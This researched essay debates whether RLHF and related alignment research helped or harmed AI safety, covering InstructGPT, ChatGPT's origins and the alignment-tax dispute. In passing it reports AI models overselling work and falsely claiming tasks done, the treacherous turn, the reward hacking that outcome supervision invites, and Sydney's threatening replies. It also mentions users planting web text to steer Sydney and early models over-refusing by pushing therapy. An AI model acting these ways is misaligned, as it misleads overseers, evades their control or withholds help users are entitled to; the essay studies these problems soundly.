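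In a comment on *The case for a negative alignment tax*, the user tailcalled claimed that RLHF makes alignment worse by covering up failures, and that if market forces favour it, this amounts to "a huge positive alignment tax". AE Studio agreed that RLHF was far from perfect, but said that for current models the claim seemed "empirically false" when compared with not using RLHF at all.

Tailcalled answered that AE Studio was treating alignment as a trait that models have to varying degrees. RLHF trains models to avoid actions that people recognise as bad, so anyone who measures the trait by counting such actions will find little misalignment almost by definition, whatever effect the models eventually have on society. AE Studio replied with the example of a model that explains how to make anthrax to anyone who asks. Companies' finished models don't do this by default, largely because of techniques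 like RLHF, and AE Studio thought a world without any such technique would be more dangerous.

Concealment is a problem when RLHF can remove the visible signs of a fault without removing the fault, and much less of one when the visible behaviour is the only concern. Suppose half of all models have a serious hidden fault, and that without RLHF a safety test catches 80% of the faulty models but also wrongly flags 10% of the sound ones. A model that passes then has about an 18% chance of being faulty (0.2 out of 0.2 + 0.9). Now suppose RLHF leaves the fault alone but teaches both kinds of model to behave well in the test, so that 99% of each pass. A model that passes now has a 50% chance of being faulty, the same as if it had not been tested. In this case tailcalled is right that good behaviour gives false comfort. In the anthrax example, however, the visible behaviour is itself the harm. A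 model that doesn't give the instructions has not helped the person who asked, whatever is going on inside it.

Tailcalled expanded the argument in *RLHF is the worst possible thing done when facing the alignment problem* (2024). Tailcalled adds the spillover argument and warns that people who think RLHF might solve alignment will stop looking for a real solution. The essay also concedes a lot by saying that someone else would probably have invented RLHF, so its actual inventors may have had little effect. One reader replied that Christiano and his colleagues had probably never meant RLHF to give AI the right values, and that the dispute might be less about RLHF than about what kind of AI risk to expect. The second point seems right, because much of the essay depends on a prediction that unrestricted conflict between AI systems will force them to pursue a single goal without limit. Anyone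 who doubts that prediction has much less reason to accept the claim in the title.

More recent evidence fits the narrower claim that models learn to look good. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026) reports that AI systems oversell their work, fail to mention problems and claim to have finished when they clearly have not, mostly on larger or harder tasks. These are the faults one would expect if training rewarded apparent success. However, the post relies on its author's experience, and other kinds of training that reward apparent success could produce the same faults. Redwood Research also noticed the faults, so training had not hidden them completely.

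### How the arguments can fail separately

Each argument depends on a different claim about the world. The table gives four possible discoveries and their consequences.

| If it turned out that... | Spillover | Redirection | Concealment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| faster AI progress does no harm | Fails | Stands | Stands |
| companies would have developed RLHF just as soon without safety researchers | Fails as a criticism of those researchers | Gets stronger | Stands |
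| commercial interest adds safety researchers and takes none away from unprofitable problems | Stands | Mostly fails | Stands |
| good tests can find the faults that raters miss | Stands | Stands | Mostly fails |

The second row is awkward for critics who argue both spillover and redirection, as Nielsen does. The more likely it is that companies would have done the work anyway, the stronger the case that safety researchers wasted their effort, but the weaker the case that they sped up progress. Both criticisms can still be partly true if the researchers brought RLHF forward by a year or two and then kept improving it after companies had taken over.

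### Whether safety research can raise the overall risk

Some critics argue that technical safety research can make a catastrophe more likely even when it succeeds. In one version of the argument, a company will release a powerful AI only if it puts the chance of catastrophe below 5%. It may accept a risk this high because it would keep the profits while everyone else bore most of the loss. Without safety research the risk is 30%, so the company holds back. Research cuts the risk to 4%, the company releases the AI, and the world faces a 4% risk that it would otherwise have avoided. But if the company would have released the AI at 30% anyway, the same research reduces the risk by 26 percentage points.

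Another version concerns competition between careful and reckless developers. It has four premises:

1. Developers with more capable AI improve it faster than those with less capable AI.
2. Careful developers advance more slowly than reckless ones, because safety checks cost time and money.
3. Reckless developers are more likely to cause a catastrophe.
4. Without regulation, careful developers adopt more of the safety measures that researchers recommend.

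On these premises, each new safety measure slows down the careful developers, and the reckless ones take a lead that keeps growing.

The second premise is probably the weakest. One proponent of the argument admits this, and grants that the leading companies currently have similar capabilities despite their different attitudes to safety. Some safety work also attracts business customers, which would help a careful company keep up, and AE Studio would reject the premise for any technique with a negative alignment tax. Critics can't easily use both this argument and spillover against a single technique, because spillover applies to techniques that make AI more profitable and this argument applies to techniques that hold their users back. Even if all four premises are true, they support regulation more directly than they support doing less research. The proponent recommends more policy work,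 ideally without cutting research budgets.

### The reply that capability will advance anyway

In its general answer to critics, AE Studio returned to its attractor argument that companies will keep building stronger systems "whether we like it or not", so techniques that make those systems safer are worth pursuing. This is a good reply to the deployment version of the risk argument, because a company that will release a system anyway should release the safer one.

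The claim that the world will build dangerous AI anyway is a weaker reply to the spillover argument, because dangerous AI could still arrive five years sooner or later, and those years could matter a great deal for alignment work that has to be done in sequence. The reply also weakens the advocates' own case. If companies would have developed RLHF just as soon without any safety researchers, those researchers did not speed up AI, but they also can't take credit for the value that RLHF created. An advocate who cites the trillions of dollars that Rosenblatt credited to RLHF as a reason to fund alignment research is relying on that research having made a large difference, which is hard to reconcile with assuring critics that the difference was negligible.

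The reply does not address the redirection argument and may strengthen it. If competition will force every company to adopt a profitable technique, they have good reason to look for such techniques themselves, and safety researchers could work on something else. AE Studio could answer that companies sometimes overlook valuable methods, as they may have overlooked RLHF before 2022. That would justify some early research, but not continued work on a technique after companies have adopted it.

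AE Studio wrote in the comments that it wanted techniques that "inherently improve both" alignment and capability, and that it was not celebrating every capability gain from alignment research. A technique that only hid misalignment would fail that standard. But a company under competitive pressure will adopt whatever satisfies its customers, and customers won't leave over a well-hidden fault until it does some damage. Widespread adoption therefore can't show whether a technique meets AE Studio's standard.

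## A middle view that defends the research but not the general claim

Paul Christiano, who led much of the early work on RLHF, thinks the research was worth doing, but he does not think alignment research is good for safety just because it makes models more useful. *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (Christiano, 2023) explains why he worked on the method at OpenAI between 2017 and 2020. He published the post two months after ChatGPT appeared, when some people in AI safety were blaming RLHF for the race that followed.

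### Why Christiano worked on RLHF

Since 2015 Christiano has believed that the simplest plausible way to align an AI system is for people to judge its actions by their likely consequences and train it to take actions they judge to be good. He expected simple versions of this to have problems, because people often can't tell what an action will lead to, and a system might make a "treacherous turn", behaving well until it is strong enough to overpower its supervisors. He hoped more complex methods could deal with these problems, such as debate, in which AI systems argue against each other to help a person judge.

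Before 2017, however, most machine learning researchers Christiano talked to thought human judgments were too expensive to train a system on, so they had little interest in what might go wrong afterwards. Debate and the other complex methods needed expensive judgments too. He therefore wanted to get RLHF working first, so he and others could move on to its faults.

He also thought a working system would settle arguments that theory could not. Researchers can reasonably argue about how RLHF will eventually fail, but they learn more by building it and watching. He believed that much of the earlier alignment work addressed only problems that RLHF also solves, and would be needed only if RLHF required an impractical amount of feedback. Researchers would know what to work on next once they found out whether it did.

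His other main reason was the value of practical experience. Yudkowsky often dismissed alignment plans as too complicated to work. Christiano thought some were not much more complicated than RLHF with AI assistants helping the raters, and that engineers can build complicated things in small steps. He worried that safety researchers who avoid anything that might make AI more useful, and perhaps avoid engineering altogether, would struggle to implement a solution even if they found one. *Capabilities ∩ alignment research* gives individual researchers similar advice. It points out that new capabilities can bring new weaknesses, such as vulnerability to attacks through uploaded documents, and that safety researchers are more likely to understand these weaknesses if they work with the latest models.

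One reader raised the objection, without endorsing it, that companies needed RLHF for their products anyway, so safety researchers could have left it to them and worked on problems RLHF would not solve. Christiano conceded something close to this in the comments. Most of the follow-up work did not go well on GPT-3 and seemed to start working only with later models, so researchers could have waited for someone else to develop RLHF and spent the time on approaches suited to smaller models. He had expected debate and related methods to become interesting with models about a hundred times smaller than they turned out to need. This weakens his argument that RLHF had to come first, since developing it early is worth less if the work that builds on it can't succeed for years, but it does less damage to his argument about practical experience.

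### His answers to the critics

Christiano thought RLHF affects risk mostly indirectly, by making AI more useful, and guessed that his own work had brought powerful AI forward by only a few days. He compared avoiding RLHF to lobbying against a better tax code so that taxes stay painful and the public opposes new ones. He also warned that without RLHF people would underestimate what their models could do, so progress would be slower for a while, then faster and more abrupt once they noticed.

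That last argument depends on when safety research gets done. Christiano expects most of the effective work to happen when researchers can study nearly dangerous systems, so he values a delay in 2020 much less than a later one. Someone who thinks alignment needs many years of sequential theoretical work will value an early delay more.

He was also not persuaded that RLHF conceals problems, since researchers can still train models without it. They can also use RLHF to produce hidden faults for study, by deliberately training a model with weak supervisors and having stronger ones check the results. He doubted that companies without RLHF would look for deeper solutions, and expected them to use cruder fixes. The experiment with weak supervisors is a good answer as long as stronger ones exist, but it gives less reassurance about a system whose work nobody can check.

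### Naming the failure

Christiano did not defend everything that people call RLHF research. He wrote that improving the method is not automatically alignment work, or good on balance, and that researchers should justify each project by arguing that it helps with an important failure. He was particularly interested in four kinds of work:

- preventing failures that are too rare or too dangerous to appear in the training data
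- training models to give correct answers where people can't easily judge them and no other feedback exists
- fixing clear cases in which a model seems to know something it isn't telling people, or knows what they want and does something else
- producing small laboratory examples of dangerous behaviour, such as a treacherous turn

By this standard, training a coding assistant to admit that it hasn't tested its program is a good project, and making its tone more pleasant is probably not. But most improvements to a product fix some failure, so whether a project qualifies depends largely on which failures count as important.

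A commenter objected that building the laboratory examples might itself advance capability, because researchers learn most from an example that gets its abilities in the same way as a future dangerous system. Christiano replied that researchers mainly need to give a weak system the same motive as the dangerous one, for instance by letting it earn more reward if it overpowers a weak supervisor. They can then see whether it learns to behave well until it has a chance to overpower the supervisor.

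*Dual-Useness is a Ratio* suggests comparing how much a project advances safety with how much it advances capability. It predicts that researchers with many ideas will achieve better ratios than those attached to one big idea, because they can drop the bad ones. Christiano's requirement covers only the safety half of this comparison. A project can address a serious failure and still speed up AI enough to do more harm than good.

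### Three meanings of the alignment tax

A gain in usefulness does little to settle the general claim because people use "alignment tax" for at least three quantities, as a commenter pointed out in reply to AE Studio's *The case for a negative alignment tax*. Two of them concern transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to change society completely.

- **The nearest-system gap** is how much harder it is to build the safe transformative system closest to existing technology than the closest dangerous one.
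- **The likely-system gap** makes a similar comparison for the systems people will probably build. It is the expected difficulty of a likely system, given that it is safe, minus the expected difficulty of a likely system of any kind.
- **The usefulness cost** is how much the average effort on alignment subtracts from AI's broader capability or usefulness.

Leike's performance, development and deployment taxes mostly fall under the usefulness cost. Yudkowsky's estimate of the extra time a careful project needs is closer to the nearest-system gap.

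Suppose the nearest dangerous system is 10 years of work away and the nearest safe one is 14. Developers won't necessarily build either. Three-quarters of the systems they might build are dangerous and take 11 years on average. The rest are safe and take 15 on average, so the overall average is 12. An alignment team then finds a way to make assistants follow instructions better. The work uses 1% of the developer's budget and makes the assistants 5% more useful, for a net gain in usefulness of about 4%. Engineers use the improved assistants to write code, which shortens every project by a year.

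| Years of work | Before | After the new technique | If developers also switch to safer designs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nearest dangerous system | 10 | 9 | 9 |
| Nearest safe system | 14 | 13 | 13 |
| **Nearest-system gap** | **4** | **4** | **4** |
| Average likely system | 12 | 11 | 13 |
| Average likely system that is safe | 15 | 14 | 14 |
| **Likely-system gap** | **3** | **3** | **1** |

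In the middle column, the capability gains from alignment research more than make up for the effort spent on it, but a safe system still takes four years longer to build than a dangerous one, and the dangerous one can arrive a year earlier. There is reason to expect such a gap in reality, because a developer can probably build a very competent agent without giving it anything like human compassion, and the agent would be profitable for as long as people could control it.

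AE Studio accepted the distinction but said its claim was more specific than a negative usefulness cost. It wanted techniques that would lead developers who care only about capability to adopt safer designs and abandon approaches that offer similar gains without the safety. The last column shows what this could achieve. Three-quarters of the likely systems are now safe, because the safer designs earn more money along the way, and the likely-system gap falls to one year. This would be a big improvement, but the nearest dangerous system is still only nine years away, and one reckless developer could build it. To close that gap as well, a technique would have to shorten the safe route by at least four years more than the dangerous one.

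### Dual-use and joint techniques

AE Studio's answer requires joint techniques, meaning ones whose safety effect produces the gain in capability. Dual-use techniques, which developers can apply to either purpose, are not enough. A commenter had given a good example of dual use, an AI agent that thinks through the consequences of an action before taking it. The agent can check whether a plan will work, whether it will hurt anyone, or both. A developer who wants only capability will include the first check and leave out the second, which takes a little extra time.

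This suggests testing a technique by removing whatever makes the system safer and seeing whether the gain in capability disappears. If the gain remains, the technique is dual-use.

RLHF, AE Studio's best example of a joint technique, seems to fail this test. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) collected separate data for helpfulness and harmlessness. For helpfulness, crowdworkers asked for help with ordinary tasks and chose the better answer. For harmlessness, they tried to provoke bad behaviour, for example by asking for help with a bank robbery, and chose the more harmful answer so that the model could learn to avoid it. Reward models trained mainly on one set did much worse than chance on the other, which means that a model trained on helpfulness often preferred the harmful answer.

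A developer can therefore leave out the harmlessness data and still get a helpful assistant, although Bai and colleagues found it far easier to provoke such a model into harmful answers. Some of their early models were trained with too much weight on harmlessness and recommended therapy or other professional help to users who expressed any displeasure, which made them much less useful. Mixing helpfulness and harmlessness data worked well, especially in larger models, but the developer still has to choose the proportions.

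RLHF passes the test only if alignment means doing what the user wants. One commenter took roughly this view, writing that an AI that ignores all instructions is neither useful nor aligned. Under that definition, becoming more useful and becoming more aligned are almost the same thing, so we should expect them to happen together. The definition also implies that a model that helps a user rob a bank is well aligned.

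In experiments on process supervision, a language model writes many solutions to a math problem, and a second model, the verifier, estimates which are correct. Under outcome supervision, the verifier learns from an automatic check of the final answer, so it also learns to approve bad reasoning that happens to reach the right number. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman and colleagues (2023) used process supervision instead, in which people mark each step. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) puts the improvement over outcome supervision at about 8%, though the human labels were expensive.

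Lightman and colleagues called this a negative alignment tax. They argued that rewarding steps people endorse is inherently safer than rewarding results, because a model trained on results may learn to exploit the reward. Marking each step improves both accuracy and oversight, so a developer that goes back to checking only the final answer loses both gains. *Right Is Not Enough* (2025), a paper on the pitfalls of outcome supervision, describes a step-by-step verifier that looks for faults such a developer could miss, such as working through particular examples when the problem needs a general proof.

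But process supervision is a joint technique only for one type of failure, reaching an acceptable result by an unacceptable route. The people marking the steps check whether the mathematics is right. They could also mark whether each step of a cyberattack works, and the model would become better at cyberattacks. Lightman and colleagues measured the gain in accuracy but argued for the gain in safety without measuring it, and they did not know whether their results would hold outside mathematics. A stronger model might learn to write steps that look good to the people marking them.

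Engineers have since applied the idea in other fields. *Thinking Costs Tokens* (2026) cites the result to justify a program that checks the arithmetic and sources behind answers about company finances. The program is meant to make the answers more accurate, and AE Studio hopes safety techniques will spread for the same kind of reason. The example is much better evidence that the techniques will spread than that they will still provide safety in systems that pose a serious danger.

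### What each side would still dispute

Christiano agrees with the advocates that safety researchers should not avoid work just because it is useful, and he expects further RLHF work to make models more useful but still be good on balance. AE Studio would probably object that he undervalues profit as a way to spread safety. His requirement gives no reason to prefer the more profitable of two projects that address the same failure equally well.

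He concedes more to the critics than advocates usually do, since he denies that commercial success shows progress on alignment. *Some background for reasoning about dual-use alignment research*, which builds on his post, concedes still more. It accepts that people mostly want RLHF for its intended purpose, getting complicated human preferences into an AI, and that RLHF is therefore less threatening than research with unrelated uses. But it warns that even such research can make larger models worth building before anyone knows how to make them safe. It recommends thinking several steps ahead about what a discovery will make possible, and sometimes giving up a project that looks safe and profitable.

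*Differential acceleration of alignment relevant capabilities* uses the prompt "let's think step by step" to illustrate how difficult it is to think ahead. The prompt looked like a harmless way to get a model to reflect, but according to the post it led to reasoning models, a breakthrough in capability. A researcher in that position could have named a real failure, met Christiano's requirement and still sped up AI without expecting to. The post therefore recommends that researchers on dual-use projects let others criticise their plans, in public where that is safe, and decide in advance what they will do with a dangerous result.

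## Did human feedback training make ChatGPT useful?

Much of the advocates' case depends on what happened at OpenAI in 2022. In his Wall Street Journal op-ed, Rosenblatt wrote that ChatGPT was "the same underlying model as before, but it had suddenly become useful". But ChatGPT differed from GPT-3, which OpenAI had offered since 2020, in at least five ways: its underlying model was stronger, it was trained on example dialogues, it was then trained further with RLHF, people could chat with it on a website, and it was free. Any of these might help explain why so many people used it.

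The clearest evidence about human feedback comes from the earlier InstructGPT project, where researchers trained the same base model in several ways and compared the results.

### What InstructGPT achieved

Ouyang and colleagues hired contractors through the freelance platform Upwork and the data company Scale AI, choosing those who did well on a screening test. Candidates had to, among other things, recognise sensitive material and rank answers much as the researchers did. Most of those hired were English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia.

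The contractors had to write the first prompts themselves, because customers rarely gave GPT-3 plain instructions. OpenAI could then collect requests from customers trying an early version that accepted instructions, and these requests made up most of the later data. About 57% of them were for open-ended writing or ideas. Only about 18% were for classification or question answering, which academic tests often measure because a computer can mark the answers.

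Contractors compared the models' answers to requests from customers whose data had not been used in training. They preferred the largest InstructGPT to GPT-3 85% of the time. Both models had 175 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The contractors also preferred an InstructGPT model with only 1.3 billion parameters to the full-size GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for their customers' tasks, more work on alignment was a better investment at the time than a larger model.

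The test might have been unfair to GPT-3, because customers had written the requests for InstructGPT and the judges had also produced InstructGPT's training data. Ouyang and colleagues also tested the models on requests that customers had written for GPT-3, and brought in new contractors who had contributed no training data. Neither change made much difference to the results. However, the judges were still contractors who had to guess what customers had wanted.

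On tasks such as summarising, where an answer should contain only what is in the source, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, against 41% for GPT-3. The improvements in safety were smaller. InstructGPT gave about 25% fewer toxic answers than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for respect, about as many when it didn't, and far more when the prompt asked for toxicity. It was no less biased than GPT-3. The model had become better at following instructions, which supports the claim about usefulness much more than any claim about safety.

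RLHF also lowered InstructGPT's scores on several public tests, including reading comprehension (SQuAD and DROP), choosing the sensible ending to a passage (HellaSwag) and translation from French. Ouyang and colleagues recovered much of the loss by adding a third term to the training objective:

expected reward − β × KL + γ × average log-probability of original training text

The new term rewards the model for still being good at predicting the kind of text it was pretrained on, and γ sets the term's weight. With this term, the model overtook GPT-3 on HellaSwag but still trailed it on DROP, SQuAD and translation. The contractors liked its answers about as much as before. Raising β, which also limits how far the model can change, worked less well, because the reward fell considerably and the scores on SQuAD and DROP never fully recovered.

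The remaining losses probably mattered little to customers. Kahn (2022), writing in Fortune when OpenAI announced InstructGPT, thought that once a model performed well enough, most businesses wanted it to be safe and trustworthy, and that academic tests might not predict well what they would buy.

### How much of the gain came from RLHF

The 85% figure comes from comparing InstructGPT with a raw base model, so it measures the effect of the whole procedure, including supervised fine-tuning. Ouyang and colleagues also compared InstructGPT with other ways of getting GPT-3 to follow instructions.

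| Version of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 | How often contractors preferred InstructGPT |
| --- | --- |
| No help | 85% |
| A carefully chosen prompt with worked examples | 71% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on the contractors' own answers | 73% |
| Fine-tuning on FLAN, a public collection of language tasks | 78% |
| Fine-tuning on T0, a similar collection | 79% |

A figure of 50% would mean the contractors had no preference. Two of the researchers had competed to find the best prompt, each spending an hour on the search. FLAN and T0 each supplied about a million examples, so InstructGPT's advantage over them did not come from the amount of data. Ouyang and colleagues thought academic tasks were too unlike the customers' requests.

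RLHF therefore beat every alternative tested, including imitation of good answers. The formula that converts a difference in reward into a predicted preference gives a rough estimate of how much it added. InstructGPT was preferred to plain GPT-3 85% of the time, which corresponds to a gap of about 1.7 points, and to the supervised model 73% of the time, which corresponds to a gap of about 1 point. On that scale, supervised fine-tuning contributed about 0.7 points and RLHF about 1.

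This is only a rough estimate. By the same arithmetic, the good prompt did slightly better than supervised fine-tuning, although Ouyang and colleagues' other comparisons put the prompt behind. InstructGPT was trained on the contractors' rankings as well as their written answers, so some of its lead over the supervised model may come from the extra human data.

Comparisons may also teach some things better than examples do. When OpenAI (2022) launched ChatGPT, it explained that supervised training can mislead a model because the ideal answer depends on what the model knows, while a human example depends on what its author knows. If a contractor writes down the date of an obscure battle, a model that doesn't know the date may learn to state one anyway. Someone comparing answers can mark down a wrong guess, but only if they notice it, and OpenAI admitted that its reinforcement learning had no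 source of truth.

### What changed between GPT-3 and ChatGPT

The names of OpenAI's models make the history hard to follow. The table lists the versions that matter here.

| Model | Year | Underlying model | Further training | Access |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | GPT-3 | None | Developer service |
| InstructGPT, as in the research paper | 2022 | GPT-3 | Supervised, then RLHF | Developer service |
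| text-davinci-002 | 2022 | GPT-3.5 | Supervised | Developer service |
| text-davinci-003 | 2022 | GPT-3.5 | Supervised, then RLHF | Developer service |
| ChatGPT | 2022 | GPT-3.5 | Supervised on dialogues, then RLHF | Free website |

ChatGPT's underlying model had changed since GPT-3, but not since the previous spring. GPT-3.5 finished training in early 2022, according to OpenAI's launch post. Jan Leike, who worked on ChatGPT, said in an interview for *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built* (Heaven, 2023) that the same basic models had been available to developers for almost a year.

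Rosenblatt's sentence is therefore true of GPT-3.5 but not of GPT-3. But he was contrasting ChatGPT with AI that ignored requests, and by 2022 the GPT-3.5 models OpenAI offered for general writing already followed instructions. GPT-3 did behave like his genius who ignores requests, but ChatGPT was built on a different, stronger model.

Access changed even more. *GPT-3.5 + ChatGPT* quotes Sam Altman's tweet that GPT-3 took about 24 months to reach a million signups. MIT Technology Review's *ChatGPT is everywhere. Here’s where it came from* (2023) cites estimates that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in January 2023, two months after launch. The bank UBS derived that figure from web traffic data, and it may be far too high. Khaleej Times' *How ChatGPT kicked off an AI arms race* reports more than 30 million users after two months, citing two people with knowledge of the numbers. Even the lower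 figure is 30 times GPT-3's signups after two years.

OpenAI released text-davinci-003 in the same week as ChatGPT. It was also a GPT-3.5 model trained with RLHF, but the public did not rush to use it, which suggests that ChatGPT's website and price mattered a great deal. But they were not enough by themselves. Meta had released its chatbot BlenderBot a few months earlier, and Khaleej Times describes it as a flop. Meta withdrew another system, Galactica, after three days.

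If a product needs a strong model, suitable training and easy access, removing any one of them could destroy most of its value. Each could therefore be credited with nearly all of ChatGPT's success, and the shares would add up to far more than 100%. Rosenblatt credited RLHF with trillions of dollars in this way, but the same argument could be made for the chat window.

The people who built ChatGPT were less sure of the explanation. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, told Heaven that standard tests showed little difference in raw capability between ChatGPT and the earlier models, but that ChatGPT was "more accessible and usable". Liam Fedus said adding conversational data had a big positive effect. OpenAI used conversations for both imitation training and RLHF, so his remark doesn't show how much each contributed. Leike said the model had become more aligned with what people wanted from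 it, and that the team did not understand why it had spread so fast. The description of RLHF as ChatGPT's "secret sauce" was Heaven's.

### The dispute between Habryka and Christiano

Habryka called RLHF "approximately the only difference from GPT-3". Christiano replied that capability had increased significantly between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, and that earlier chatbots had mostly failed because their underlying models were much weaker. Habryka's statement is wrong as stated, but his argument could still hold if a chatbot built on GPT-3.5 without RLHF would have been much worse.

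Christiano thought ChatGPT would have been nearly as good with supervised training on good dialogues instead of RLHF. He had seen direct comparisons between text-davinci-002, which OpenAI had trained to imitate good answers, and text-davinci-003, which added RLHF. They suggested a real but modest improvement. The comparison is useful because both models came from GPT-3.5. But OpenAI's description of text-davinci-002 says that its training examples included model answers that human raters had given top marks, so it had already benefited from human feedback. The comparison therefore measures only what reinforcement learning added to that benefit.

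Habryka answered that preventing controversial answers would be much harder with written examples than with RLHF. Sandhini Agarwal, who worked on policy at OpenAI, told Heaven that ChatGPT had "automatically learned refusal behavior" from training on human preferences, which gives Habryka's claim some support.

Other people in the discussion put more weight on the interface. One thought a mixture of imitation and clever prompting would have impressed journalists and investors just as much, as long as it was free and easy to use. Another had gotten poor results from small conversational tests of OpenAI's earlier models, and found ChatGPT noticeably better on the day it came out. A third thought ChatGPT's ability to keep track of a longer conversation was the main change, which might have had nothing to do with RLHF.

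Microsoft seemed to provide a test in early 2023, when it opened a chatbot in its Bing search engine. The chatbot, known by the code name Sydney, soon became notorious for hostile and threatening replies. The writer Gwern Branwen guessed that Microsoft had trained Sydney on chat transcripts without RLHF. Habryka concluded that, if the guess was right, Sydney showed that the next best method produced an "economically unviable" result. He predicted that Microsoft would need RLHF to fix it and offered to bet that more supervised training would still leave failures much worse than ChatGPT's.

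Christiano thought Sydney showed only that Microsoft had done the supervised training badly. Sydney often repeated itself, and did so more than text-davinci-002 or Google's chatbot LaMDA, although both of those models lacked RLHF. Habryka accepted that poor data might be the explanation but remained sceptical.

Sydney differed from ChatGPT in other ways too. OpenAI told Heaven that Bing ran on one of its "next-generation models", which Microsoft had customised for search. Sydney could also read web pages, and some users planted text online to influence it. Sydney is weak evidence that a good chatbot needed RLHF, because there were so many differences and we have only a guess about how it was trained.

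Christiano's comparison has a weakness, though. Branwen pointed out that a small difference on ordinary questions may be little help to a company in predicting what will happen when users deliberately try to make the model misbehave. Another commenter suggested that RLHF might add only a little to a model's good answers while preventing many more of its bad ones. A few bad answers can stop a company from launching a chatbot, so Christiano may be right about quality and still underestimate how much RLHF mattered.

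### How far simpler methods go

Later experiments tested Christiano's view more directly. In *LIMA* (2023), Zhou, Liu and colleagues, most of them at Meta, fine-tuned a base model with 65 billion parameters on 1,000 examples, without RLHF. They took 750 of the examples from internet forums and similar sites and wrote the other 250 themselves. People then compared the model's answers to 300 new prompts with those of commercial systems, and judged them as good as or better than text-davinci-003's in 65% of cases and GPT-4's in 43%.

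Zhou and colleagues suggested that a model learns almost all of its knowledge and abilities during pretraining, and that alignment mainly teaches it which style to use with people. If so, RLHF was one of several ways to bring out abilities that GPT-3.5 already had. However, LIMA's training still drew on human preferences, because the researchers picked forum answers partly by their votes, and thousands of strangers had in effect done some of the ranking. The researchers also warned that LIMA was less robust than commercial products and could give a weak answer to a hostile prompt.

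*The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, by Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), went further and left out the extra training. The researchers first compared the tokens (words or pieces of words) that a base model and its aligned version would choose at each point in an answer. For a small version of Meta's Llama 2, the aligned model's choice was also the base model's first choice about 78% of the time, and one of its top three about 92% of the time. Most of the differences were in style, such as greetings and warnings.

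They then gave base models a fixed prompt containing instructions and three worked examples. On 1,000 test requests, with GPT-4 as the main judge, the largest Llama 2 base model did about as well with this prompt as the version Meta had tuned with RLHF. But Zhao and colleagues tried the same prompt on other established tests in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (2024) and found that it fell short of fine-tuning, especially with stronger base models.

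Judges in all these experiments may have rewarded style. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues trained smaller models to copy ChatGPT's answers. Crowdworkers rated about 70% of these models' answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's, but the training had barely improved the models' accuracy on tasks the examples didn't cover. LIMA's 65% score may therefore exaggerate how close imitation came to RLHF. The same doubt applies to InstructGPT's 85%, particularly since OpenAI said its trainers preferred longer answers that looked more comprehensive.

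Other work found that RLHF still helps when the model and the data are similar. In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) found that RLHF raised a supervised model's win rate against text-davinci-003 by about ten percentage points. Meta's researchers reported in *Llama 2* (2023) that after about 27,000 high-quality examples, their supervised model often wrote answers as good as those people wrote for it. They then shifted their effort to having people compare answers, and collected more than a million comparisons. Imitation is a cheap way to get a good assistant, but it becomes less useful once the model writes as well as the people it copies.

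The value of RLHF may come from the human comparisons rather than the reinforcement learning. *Direct Preference Optimization*, by Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), showed how to train a model directly on people's choices, without a separate reward model. The method matched or beat standard RLHF on summaries and short dialogues. Rosenblatt cites it as a later success of alignment research. This suggests that OpenAI needed information about people's preferences for ChatGPT, and that RLHF was the method available in 2022 for using it.

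### Whether companies would have built it anyway

The method that reached customers came from safety researchers. Christiano recalls that his team at OpenAI refined its early results until they seemed ready for production, and that some members then began applying them to products under Ryan Lowe, in what became a separate team. But if people without a safety motive were about to build a useful chatbot anyway, advocates can't credit that motive for it.

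Google researchers had already made some of the same progress. *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, by Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021), came out six months before the InstructGPT paper and introduced FLAN, a model with 137 billion parameters. To improve its performance on unfamiliar tasks, they trained it on more than 60 language datasets that they had rewritten as instructions. It beat GPT-3 on 20 of 25 tests when neither model was given examples. OpenAI had given some customers an early supervised version of InstructGPT even earlier, at the beginning of 2021.

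FLAN's data did not produce a good assistant when Ouyang and colleagues used it to train GPT-3. The resulting model performed about as well as GPT-3 with a good prompt, and contractors preferred InstructGPT to it 78% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues attributed this to a shortage of varied and open-ended requests, which a company could fix by collecting better data, even if it wasn't worried about AI risk. By October 2022, a month before ChatGPT, Google had extended the approach to about 1,800 tasks and a much larger model, PaLM. Chung, Hou and colleagues reported in *Scaling Instruction-Finetuned Language Models* that people preferred the result to the base model 79% of the time on open-ended requests. That is not far below the 85% for InstructGPT, though the models and questions were different.

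Google also had LaMDA, which could hold a convincing conversation in early 2022, many months before ChatGPT. Its developers had used human ratings to fine-tune it and to choose among its possible answers, but they had not used RLHF. Google kept it from general release, and seems to have lacked the willingness to release such a model more than the technique to build one.

Habryka countered this sort of argument well by pointing out that no other capability-focused laboratory had built its own RLHF system by the time ChatGPT appeared, even though Christiano and colleagues had published the method in 2017. He left out Anthropic because many of its staff had come from OpenAI. If RLHF was an obvious way to make money, it is strange that nobody else was using it. Christiano answered that Schulman's team, which built ChatGPT, would probably have developed RLHF or something equally good. Schulman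 specialised in reinforcement learning and had turned to language models after the success of GPT-3. Habryka thought that Schulman also cared about safety, and might have stayed away from RLHF if someone had persuaded him that it would speed up commercialisation. Christiano doubted this because he thought Schulman wanted to make useful things.

Neither of them could show what Schulman would have done. Meta's experience is more informative, because it released a version of Llama 2 trained with RLHF less than eight months after ChatGPT. A capable company could clearly build such a system quickly once it knew that the effort was worthwhile. Without OpenAI's safety researchers, it might have lacked a reason to try. Those researchers may have supplied that reason a year or so early, but nobody has good evidence for the exact time.

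A chatbot trained only by imitation could probably have appeared at about the same time as ChatGPT, since OpenAI already had text-davinci-002 and would have needed little more than good dialogues and a website. It would have been somewhat less helpful and probably easier to provoke, which might have kept a cautious company from releasing it. If released, it could still have shown millions of people what GPT-3.5 could do.

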